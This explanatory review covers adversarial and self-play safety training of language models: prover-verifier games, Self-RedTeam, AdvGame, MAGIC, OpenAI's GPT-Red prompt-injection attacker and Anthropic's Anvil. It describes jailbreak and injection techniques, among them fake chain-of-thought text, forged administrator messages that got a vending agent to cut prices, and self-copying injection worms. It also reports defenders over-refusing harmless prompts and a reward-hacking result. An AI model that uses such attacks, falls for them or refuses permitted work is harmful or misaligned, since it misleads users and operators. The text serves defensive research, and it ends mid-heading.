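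Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became accurate but hard to follow. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging less optimised solutions. Training with the verifier kept the solutions as easy to judge as the starting model's, but raised accuracy only half as much as training on correctness alone, to about 60% rather than 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

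The sneaky role may be necessary for this benefit. In another version, the prover had no role and only tried to get a high score from the verifier. The verifier still became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately than before. Both this result and the finding that people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds come from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

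The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either problem.

They suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with much smaller models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they convinced a small verifier, without changing the answers. A sneaky translator argued for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy after translation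 was 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right.

The separate translator therefore avoided the loss of accuracy, but the 22.3% figure may exaggerate the benefit. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could also have lowered its accuracy. They noted that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

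Debate is a related method in which two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. The judge sees both sides, whereas the verifier in a prover-verifier game sees one solution at a time. Debate may help a weak judge more, because each side has a reason to point out the other's errors. The early experiments that Kirchner and colleagues review had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not help judges with limited time. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Most of this research used questions about a short story, with quotations from the text as evidence, so it is weak evidence about judging difficult reasoning. But debate may need less outside grading. The prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues and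 of Kim and Lee both need a correct answer for every training problem. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained models only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, and their debates still helped both people and weaker models to judge.

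## How do an attacker and a defender improve each other, and should they share weights?

Developers test language models by red-teaming, or attacking a model to find requests that it handles badly. A typical attack, or jailbreak, rewords a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. When another language model writes the attacks, developers have usually first trained that attacker against the current defender, then trained the defender to resist the attacks that worked, and repeated the two steps.

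The problem with this sequence is that each side trains against a fixed opponent and learns that opponent's quirks, so part of what it learned is out of date by the time it meets the opponent's next version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested each side separately. An attacker that trained against a frozen defender drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from, and about half of its rewrites lost the original intent. A defender that trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, but did worse on most other safety tests than one that trained against a learning attacker.

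### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system that Liu and colleagues first released in 2025, updates attacker and defender in the same run. A single language model plays both roles:

1. The model receives a request and an instruction to attack. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. It rewrites the request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious.
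3. The same model, now with an instruction to defend, sees only the rewritten request and answers it. In both roles the model reasons privately first.
4. A classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer, and another for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets exactly the opposite, and both results update the shared weights.

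The attacker also gets a small reward for keeping the request's original intent, and both roles get one for following the output format, so only the main part of the game is zero-sum.

Suppose harmful answers score below zero, safe ones score zero or more, and a plain refusal always scores zero. That zero-sum part then guarantees that, at equilibrium, no prompt gets an answer that scores below zero on average. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If the answers to some prompt averaged below zero, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

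This condition requires that no possible prompt would serve the attacker better, which is almost the same as assuming that the defender has no weakness left. Training can only show that the current attacker has stopped finding weaknesses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice. The guarantee also covers only what the reward model counts as unsafe.

The guarantee also concerns average scores, so a defender could answer some prompt harmfully half the time (−1) and excellently the other half (+1) and still average zero. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The paper calls computing this equilibrium exactly "generally intractable" for language models.

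The defender might be useless even at equilibrium. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that always refusing and answering every prompt perfectly can both be equilibria of the theorem's game. Self-RedTeam's training reward is less prone to this problem because it penalises refusals of harmless requests. But it also breaks the theorem's assumption that every refusal scores zero, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

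The practical gains don't depend on the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and cut attack success rates by up to 95%. The attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning, by one measure, than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender. One 2025 experiment started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B without refusals, which answered 99% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. Self-play lowered that rate to 24%, compared with 43% after training on fixed attacks. However, the self-play model answered only 81% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 89% for the model trained on fixed attacks, so some of its advantage may have come from refusing more often.

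### AdvGame

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) changed both the reward and the division of roles. Their system, AdvGame, developed at Meta, trains the attacker and defender as separate models in the same run. The defender should deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a related subject, rather than just refusing.

This makes a zero-sum reward risky. If the attacker won whenever the defender deflected badly, it could win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense:

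| Defender's answer to a harmful request | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| Safe, related information | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Nonsense | Loses | Wins | Loses |

AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A nonsensical response counts as neither, and both sides lose. If the attacker were rewarded for nonsense, it would learn to confuse the defender, because that is easier than persuading it to help with something harmful, and the defender would get little practice against real attacks.

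How serious the problem is depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's classifier would probably label a nonsensical answer as harmless and not a refusal. For a harmless request, that is the defender's best result, so the attacker has less to gain from eliciting nonsense. MAGIC uses a similar, largely zero-sum reward and also trains well. The argument therefore seems right for a judge that scores answer quality, but it doesn't rule out every zero-sum reward.

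In each training step, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge model compares the answers in pairs instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at scoring one consistently. The judge sees the original request but not the attacker's version, so the attacker can't write text that manipulates the judge. The defender learns to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The judge then compares the better answer to each version, and the attacker learns from that comparison in the same way.

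Hiding the attacker's version from the judge creates another loophole. Suppose the original request is for a cake recipe and the attacker rewrites it as a question about the weather. The defender answers helpfully, but the judge sees a request for a recipe and an answer about the weather, which looks like a deflection. AdvGame therefore first checks that each version keeps the meaning of the original. A version that fails this check always loses to one that passes, and the defender doesn't train on it.

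Each network also has a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's recent weights. These copies write the attacks and answers during training, so each side faces an opponent that changes gradually. After training, the copies are the finished models.

Paulus and colleagues tested these choices one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. Freezing the attacker made the defender less safe, as did generating the training texts with the latest weights instead of averaged ones. Scoring answers individually produced higher rewards during training but lower safety and general ability, a sign of reward hacking. But when they trained AdvGame with GRPO, which uses scores, the defender was safer without weight averaging.

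The table gives results on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes ready-made jailbreaks. The last column counts harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

| Model and training | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% |
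| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% |

On Qwen, AdvGame prevented most of the attacks that Self-RedTeam let through, with little loss of compliance. Llama lost far more compliance, refusing about three in ten harmless prompts after AdvGame training. Self-RedTeam reduced Llama's compliance almost as much, so the problem isn't specific to AdvGame. But the AdvGame-trained Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. The model seems to have learned to refuse prompts written in the elaborate style of an attack, even when the underlying request was harmless.

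### The case for and against shared weights

Sharing weights saves memory, but in the 2025 experiments it also led Self-RedTeam's attacker to sometimes refuse to write harmful attacks. Liu and colleagues saw this as a safety benefit, since the finished model retains less of the attacker's behavior. Paulus and colleagues list an attacker that becomes "too safe" among the ways self-play can fail, because the defender then has little to learn from. They also argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. They had to start their own Llama attacker from a version without refusals, because the ordinary model would not write attacks.

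La Malfa and colleagues expressed the objection mathematically. Each role has its own gradient, which here points towards higher reward. To first order, a step along one role's gradient changes the other's reward in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a network has two weights, the defender's gradient is (3, 1) and the attacker's is (−2, 1). Ignoring the effect of each side's change on its opponent, a small step along each role's own gradient would raise the defender's reward in proportion to 3² + 1² = 10 and the attacker's in proportion to (−2)² + 1² = 5. A shared network moves by the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), which reduces the defender's gain to 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 and the attacker's to −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0.

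In this example, the attacker stops improving and the defender loses a source of harder attacks. The argument shows that the two roles can interfere with each other, but not by how much in a model with billions of weights, where the two instructions may rely on largely different parts of the network. Self-RedTeam also scales rewards separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical for training one model on opposite goals.

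La Malfa and colleagues proposed a middle course, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. It freezes one base model and trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour. One adapter is active when the model attacks and the other when it defends, so an update for one role can't change the other. Each setting they tried added between 0.9% and 3.3% to the number of weights. The reward is the same as in Self-RedTeam, which makes this the closest available comparison of shared and separate training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5 models of three sizes:

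| Size and attacks | Original | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 billion, WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 7 billion, HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 7 billion, WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion, HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| 14 billion, WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Separate adapters were clearly better for the smallest model, about equal for the middle one and worse on both of these tests for the largest. Even the smallest model may have done better because freezing the base model prevented damage, rather than because the roles were separate. Self-RedTeam changes every weight, and it lowered that model's average on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapters left it at 73.8%. A better control would have both roles share one adapter. Some adapter runs also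 collapsed into nonsense, such as long strings of exclamation marks.

The attackers differed more than the defenders. Attackers with their own adapters succeeded on 35% of 100 harmful requests against the original 3-billion-weight model and 24% against the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. This fits the theory that shared weights hold the attacker back. But at 7 billion weights, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded more than twice as often as Self-RedTeam's and still did not produce a clearly safer defender.

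MAGIC trains two separate models in alternation, and its results look much more favourable to separation. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of HarmBench's attacks from 36.3% to 5.5%, while the rate with Self-RedTeam was 23.7% in the same tests. But MAGIC also differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways. Its attacker is first trained on worked examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, and a different classifier supplies the rewards.

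AdvGame's variants suggest that these other differences matter. The variant trained with GRPO on scores has separate models, yet HarmBench attacks on its Qwen model succeeded 14.9% of the time, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. Most of AdvGame's advantage on that test therefore seems to come from learning by comparison. On WildJailbreak, the same variant did much better than Self-RedTeam (22.3% against 41.1%), so separate models or the different reward may have helped there.

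Separate weights are probably the better choice when memory allows, mainly because they give a stronger attacker. The much larger system in *GPT-Red* (2026) also keeps its attacker separate from its defenders. But none of these experiments changes only whether the weights are shared, and the claim that sharing limits Self-RedTeam's defender remains unproven.

### What makes a useful attacker

An attacker must start out strong enough to win sometimes. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft found that a defender quickly dominates an untrained attacker, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Nearly every attempt then gets the same reward, and neither side learns much. They trained the attacker alone first, then alternated between the two models every ten steps. The average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8%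 with this initial attacker training and 32.1% without it. The three runs without it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Training against a larger attacker also made the defender harder to attack. A Qwen2.5-7B defender let through 31.7% of WildJailbreak's attacks after training against an attacker of its own size, and 21.2% after training against one with 14 billion weights. But the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that it answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

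Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their defenders answer 95.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, while AdvGame's answer 81.2%. This comparison is misleading because they took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, who measured only 82.4% for the original Qwen model. Bullwinkel's group measured 95.6% for it. Both methods left XSTest compliance almost unchanged from the original model's score in the same tests.

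Co-training doesn't reliably keep the attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker converge on a narrow set of disguises, a form of mode collapse. Two techniques that encourage varied wording did not solve this, because an attacker can reword an attack without changing the idea behind it.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem that makes the first worse. As the attacker moves on to new disguises, the defender can forget how to resist the old ones. The system sorts attacks into 120 types, each combining one of 12 kinds of harm with one of 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for types it has rarely used. It also stores successful attacks and replays some of them to the defender. An attack with s recorded successes and f failures gets an estimated success rate of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). One success in one try gives 0.67, while nine in nine give 0.91,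 so a single lucky result counts for less. The system shrinks both counts every round, since old results are weak evidence about a defender that has changed. It favours attacks that look dangerous, but also retests some whose current danger is uncertain.

Wen and colleagues checked whether both sides were improving by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training. The attacker improved early on, the defender soon caught up, and the results then stabilized. They call this an equilibrium, but it falls far short of the one in the theorem. A separate automated attack method still succeeded against the final defender on 55% of HarmBench's requests.

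### The cost of refusing too much

A defender can lower any attack success rate by refusing more, so the rate means little without a count of the harmless requests that the model also turns away. MAGIC's variants, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B, show how much the first number can hide:

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
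|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Base model as attacker, without attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Full MAGIC let through more attacks than any other trained version, but it was better at telling a harmful request from a harmless one in disguise. The model trained without an attacker refused half of the disguised harmless prompts but almost none of XSTest's plain questions, so a test on plain questions alone would have missed the problem. MAGIC was less successful on a larger model with 14 billion weights, where XSTest compliance fell from 93.6% to 88.8% and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

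Private reasoning seems to help a defender tell attacks from harmless prompts, at least in Self-RedTeam. Without it, the Llama model in the 2025 experiments let through only 6% of WildJailbreak's attacks but answered just 47% of the harmless prompts.

Other defenders also lost some usefulness. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) trained a defender against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The defender cut the attack success rate by 52.6% on WildJailbreak, but it also refused more harmless requests in several settings. The defender in *CHASE* (2026) refused none of the ordinary prompts in one test, but it lost 1.92 points on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10. Its extra refusals on XSTest were concentrated on fiction and role-play. Attackers often use these formats to disguise harmful requests, so the defender had probably learned in part to recognise the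 formats rather than the harm.

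## What happened when OpenAI trained its models against GPT-Red?

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC trained defenders with at most 14 billion weights, mostly to handle harmful requests. In 2026, OpenAI used the same idea on its production models, mostly to protect them from prompt injections. The attacker, GPT-Red, is a language model that learned to write injections by attacking other models while those models learned to resist.

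Prompt injections can be direct or indirect. A direct injection is a message to the model that tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection is contained in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injections are the bigger worry for agents, which are models that use tools, because an agent that reads a malicious email may also be able to send files or spend money.

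Developers already trained models on attacks written by people or by untrained language models, but *GPT-Red* notes that models quickly overfit to such fixed collections. By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red extended this approach to many kinds of task and used far more compute.

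### One round of training

A round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as summarising tomorrow's meetings, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks an insertion point, such as the description of one calendar entry, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send a private file to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises the draft. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
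4. Programs and language models check that the final attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the injection and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI converted most of these tasks from ones it already used to train its models in browsing, email, coding and other work. The attacker therefore gets new tasks to train on whenever OpenAI trains its models on a new kind of work.

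As in AdvGame, the rewards in step 6 don't have to add up to zero. If the defender resists the injection but fails the user's task, neither side earns anything.

Step 4 is a data gate with rules based on what a real outsider could do. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but it can't change how the tools work or the files containing the user's instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or format. For tasks about harmful requests, the gate rejects any attack that includes the forbidden information and only asks for a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

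Some attacks succeeded on a technicality. In one direct task, the developer's rules banned emoji, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The grading program would count the Chinese characters as a violation, although a person probably wouldn't. OpenAI's researchers say their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases, so part of the attack success rate in direct tasks reflects flaws in the grading.

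The trial runs in step 3 make the attacker much stronger. OpenAI's researchers tested this with a frozen helpful-only model (one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones). With the same number of queries, attempts that built on earlier responses broke the defender on more tasks than independent attempts did, especially when the attacker had many queries. GPT-Red once used its queries to find a four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range. Halving the range each time takes at most 14 questions, whereas guessing could take 10,000.

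The attacker often also sees how probable each word of the defender's response was. Suppose two drafts both fail, but the second raises the probability of the first word of the harmful action from 0.1% to 10%. The attacker can then tell that the second draft came closer, which it couldn't learn from a plain "failed". These probabilities show whether a change helped, though unlike the gradient in a GAN, they don't show which words to change.

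### Why the attacker needs to learn, and needs several opponents

OpenAI ran smaller experiments before the main training run. In each, one of the smaller GPT-5 models was trained to defend against direct injections. The attacker was either a frozen language model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, or a model that learned during the run. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to injections from outside the training tasks. Like the other comparisons with frozen partners, this one doesn't show which run used less compute.

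The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Its first attacks were simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later ones were more elaborate. The researchers paired attackers and defenders from different points in training, as Wen and colleagues did with MAGIC, to check that the two sides weren't just repeating old attacks and defenses. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was building on its earlier skills instead of replacing them.

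An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn became good mainly at beating that defender. It did worse against defenders it hadn't trained against and was more likely to end up using only a few strategies. The researchers give no figures for this result.

In preliminary experiments, training against a single defender often led to mode collapse, even when both sides learned. Using a group of defenders with different strengths reduced the problem. Suppose one defender falls for fake system messages 60% of the time and for flattery 10% of the time, while another has the opposite weakness. An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds 35% of the time on average, but one that tests each defender first and then picks the right trick succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker that faced only the first defender could also reach 60% by using fake system messages every time, so it would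 have no reason to learn anything else.

In a demonstration, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender's weaknesses. But the demonstration didn't compare training against nine defenders with training against one, so the evidence that a group of defenders reduces mode collapse still comes mostly from the preliminary runs. The claim is plausible, because Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker narrow to a few disguises against a single defender.

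### From one generation of models to the next

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It trained on the full range of tasks against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using tools. During this run GPT-Red, the attacker, was the primary model, and the defenders were its partners.

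According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the company used GPT-Red to write injections for GPT-5.6's training only after GPT-Red's own training had finished, so GPT-5.6 was not one of those defenders. At production scale, then, the attacker and the defenders are trained in turns, each lasting about one generation of models. GPT-5.5 and its predecessors helped train GPT-Red, which then helped train GPT-5.6, and OpenAI expects its more robust models to help train a stronger attacker. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

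The smaller experiments showed that a learning attacker is better than an untrained one that stays frozen. GPT-Red had stopped learning by the time OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against it, but it was already highly trained and had practised on many defenders, so the experiments don't directly test OpenAI's method. They suggest that GPT-5.6 might have become more robust still if GPT-Red had kept learning alongside it, but none of OpenAI's published comparisons tests this.

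Training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which made it the largest safety training run that any developer had described publicly. If only GPT-5.6 benefited, GPT-Red would about double the compute for that model's reinforcement learning. The extra compute per model is lower if several models train on GPT-Red's attacks. But OpenAI mainly aimed to make its models more robust, not to train them faster, and it has not published a comparison with using the same compute on other defences.

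### Why the success rates range from 0.05% to 84%

OpenAI's results look inconsistent at first because they involve different targets, different attacks and different ways of counting. The table expresses them all as the attacker's success:

| Attacks | Target | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect, scenarios from a 2025 contest | GPT-5.1 | 84% of scenarios |
| Human testers, same scenarios | GPT-5.1 | 13% of scenarios |
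| GPT-Red, indirect, similar setting | GPT-5.6 | below 4% of attempts |
| Human attacks saved from the contest | GPT-5.6 | none |
| GPT-Red, direct | GPT-5.6 | 0.05% |
| "Fake chain of thought", direct | GPT-5.1 | 94.8% |
| "Fake chain of thought", direct | GPT-5.6 | 4.1% |
| Attacks, tasks and domains held out of training | GPT-5.6 | 11% to just under 50% |

The fall from 84% to below 4% comes partly from a more robust target and partly from a different way of counting. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each of eight. It has succeeded in 80% of the scenarios but 8% of the attempts. The two figures therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 is more than 20 times as robust as GPT-5.1. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, which is better evidence of improvement.

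GPT-Red's 71-point lead over the human testers comes from a combination of a capable model, the chance to test drafts and the training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the testers when it wrote attacks without trying them out, and much better when it could test them on the defender first. GPT-Red did even better. OpenAI's researchers add that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of whole classes of attack that it misses.

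Direct injections succeeded much less often than indirect ones against GPT-5.6. One likely reason is that a direct injection openly conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, while an indirect one sits inside material the model needs for its task. One direct attack, the fake chain of thought, is unusually strong. It imitates the notes a model writes to itself as it works through a problem, so the defender mistakes the attacker's text for its own reasoning. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, Chris Choquette-Choo of OpenAI compares the attack to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it.

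The high rates in the last row come partly from how OpenAI chose the tests. For one of them, its researchers measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The other tests used tasks left out of training, including all those for coding agents. The tests were meant to be hard, and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score, but GPT-5.6 still fell for many strong or unfamiliar attacks. MIT Technology Review reported that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, and just under 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

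GPT-5.6 resisted every saved attack by the contest's human testers. One attack was initially graded as a success, but that was an error. The testers had written their attacks for older models, though, and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* put the success rate for stronger injections at about 3.8% and pointed out that many would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. An attacker would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 tries and a 98% chance in 100 if the attempts were independent, but they probably aren't. For example, if the 3.8% came from a twentieth of the scenarios, where attacks worked 76% of the time, repeating the attacks would do little in the rest. OpenAI also ran these tests without the extra safeguards its models have in actual use, so real attackers should succeed less often.

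All the success rates come from OpenAI and cover only its own attacker and models. The company also reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities did not decline and that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

### A vending machine and other targets

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack included false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

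The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system that GPT-Red didn't train against. It had only one target, so it can't show how often that happens. GPT-Red also practised on a close simulation, an advantage many attackers wouldn't have.

A test on a coding agent shows more clearly what the training added. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 used the same tools, and each made three runs at ten tasks that involved getting the agent to leak data. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

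GPT-Red is weaker at hiding instructions in images and at attacks that unfold over a conversation, which people find fairly easy. OpenAI's researchers say it had less training on both, and on getting models to answer harmful requests. People can partly fill these gaps by giving GPT-Red an attack of their own and asking it for variations.

Jessica Ji, who researches AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that the approach is good and the results look very promising. She expects human expertise to remain important and wants to know where human testing is most needed. People can still find some of the attacks that GPT-Red discovers. An outside team found one very similar to the fake chain of thought at around the same time, during a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found it first,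 but updated its paper to acknowledge the other work.

### Later models

In September 2026, OpenAI described a new type of attack that it had found in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. The attack is a prompt injection that copies itself (电脑商情在线, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, 2026). An assistant that reads one in an email may include it in a reply, where the next assistant can pick it up. OpenAI had seen these injections only in its training environments. It has since made self-copying one of the attacker's goals when training future models. A small model trained in the style of GPT-Red found some of the examples, but an ordinary GPT-5.5 with coding tools found one that works through a chain of messages.

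The GPT-6 models scored higher again. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports the results from OpenAI's safety documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In tests that used GPT-Red's methods, the two models had these scores:

| Model | Direct injections resisted | Indirect injections resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% |

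On these scores, indirect injections are the main remaining problem. Sol let through 2.87% of them and GPT-5.6 just under 4%, but the two tests may have used different attacks. Both GPT-6 models were also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting attackers who sought harmful answers over several messages, however many tries the attackers had.

The documentation also reports that in other safety tests, the new models sometimes mistook an obstacle that was part of the test for a prompt injection. OpenAI says this makes the tests harder to interpret. It might also mean that training against injections makes models suspicious of harmless text, much as some defenders learned to refuse harmless requests written in the style of an attack.

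### Anvil

Anthropic announced Anvil, a different kind of automated attacker, in November 2026. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil runs many separate Claude agents in parallel, and each changes its approach in response to the target's replies. GPT-Red went through a long training run against other models, whereas Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning and on starting strategies that researchers can supply, so its success depends heavily on which Claude model it uses. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the target model itself, while Anthropic uses Anvil to test and improve classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous material.

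In one biology test with 24 combinations of question and classifier, Anvil beat human testers on 23 and matched them on the other. A capable model with good tools can therefore be a strong attacker without a training run like GPT-Red's, as GPT-5.5's results against GPT-5.1 also suggest. Anvil has also helped to strengthen defences. In tests of whether Claude models could be made to reveal their private reasoning, it needed about three times as many requests to get past the newer classifiers as the older ones. Success rates on real traffic also fell, but Anthropic made other changes in the same period and does not attribute the whole drop to Anvil.

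In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) were inspired by Anvil to automate the defender's side. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to repair a small open model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The agent wrote training examples, tested the result and tried again. On questions held back until the end, judgments that the model had given harmful help fell from 470 out of 663 to 1. But judgments that it had refused harmless questions rose from 0 to 25 out of 348, exceeding the limit Skye and Eam had set.

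## Does strength against the training partner carry over to other opponents?

A network that has learned to beat its training partner may still lose to an opponent that plays differently. During training, each network sees only the situations that the two of them create. If neither ever makes a certain kind of move, neither learns to answer it, and their scores against each other don't reveal this weakness.

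In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy would remove this worry, because no opponent can beat it on average by more than the game allows against perfect play. A strategy's *exploitability* is the most any opponent could gain against it on average. The forger who prints tens 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4 a round, but an inspector who checks at random would only break even against him. Results against a single partner therefore can't measure exploitability.

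Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. Real training can instead cycle, as GANs do, or stop well short of equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in Street Fighter, a two-player fighting game. The researchers took the highest-rated agent from each of several two-player training methods and trained a new opponent to exploit each one. Every new opponent learned to win more than half its games, so none of the original agents was close to equilibrium.

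### How a poor Go player beat KataGo

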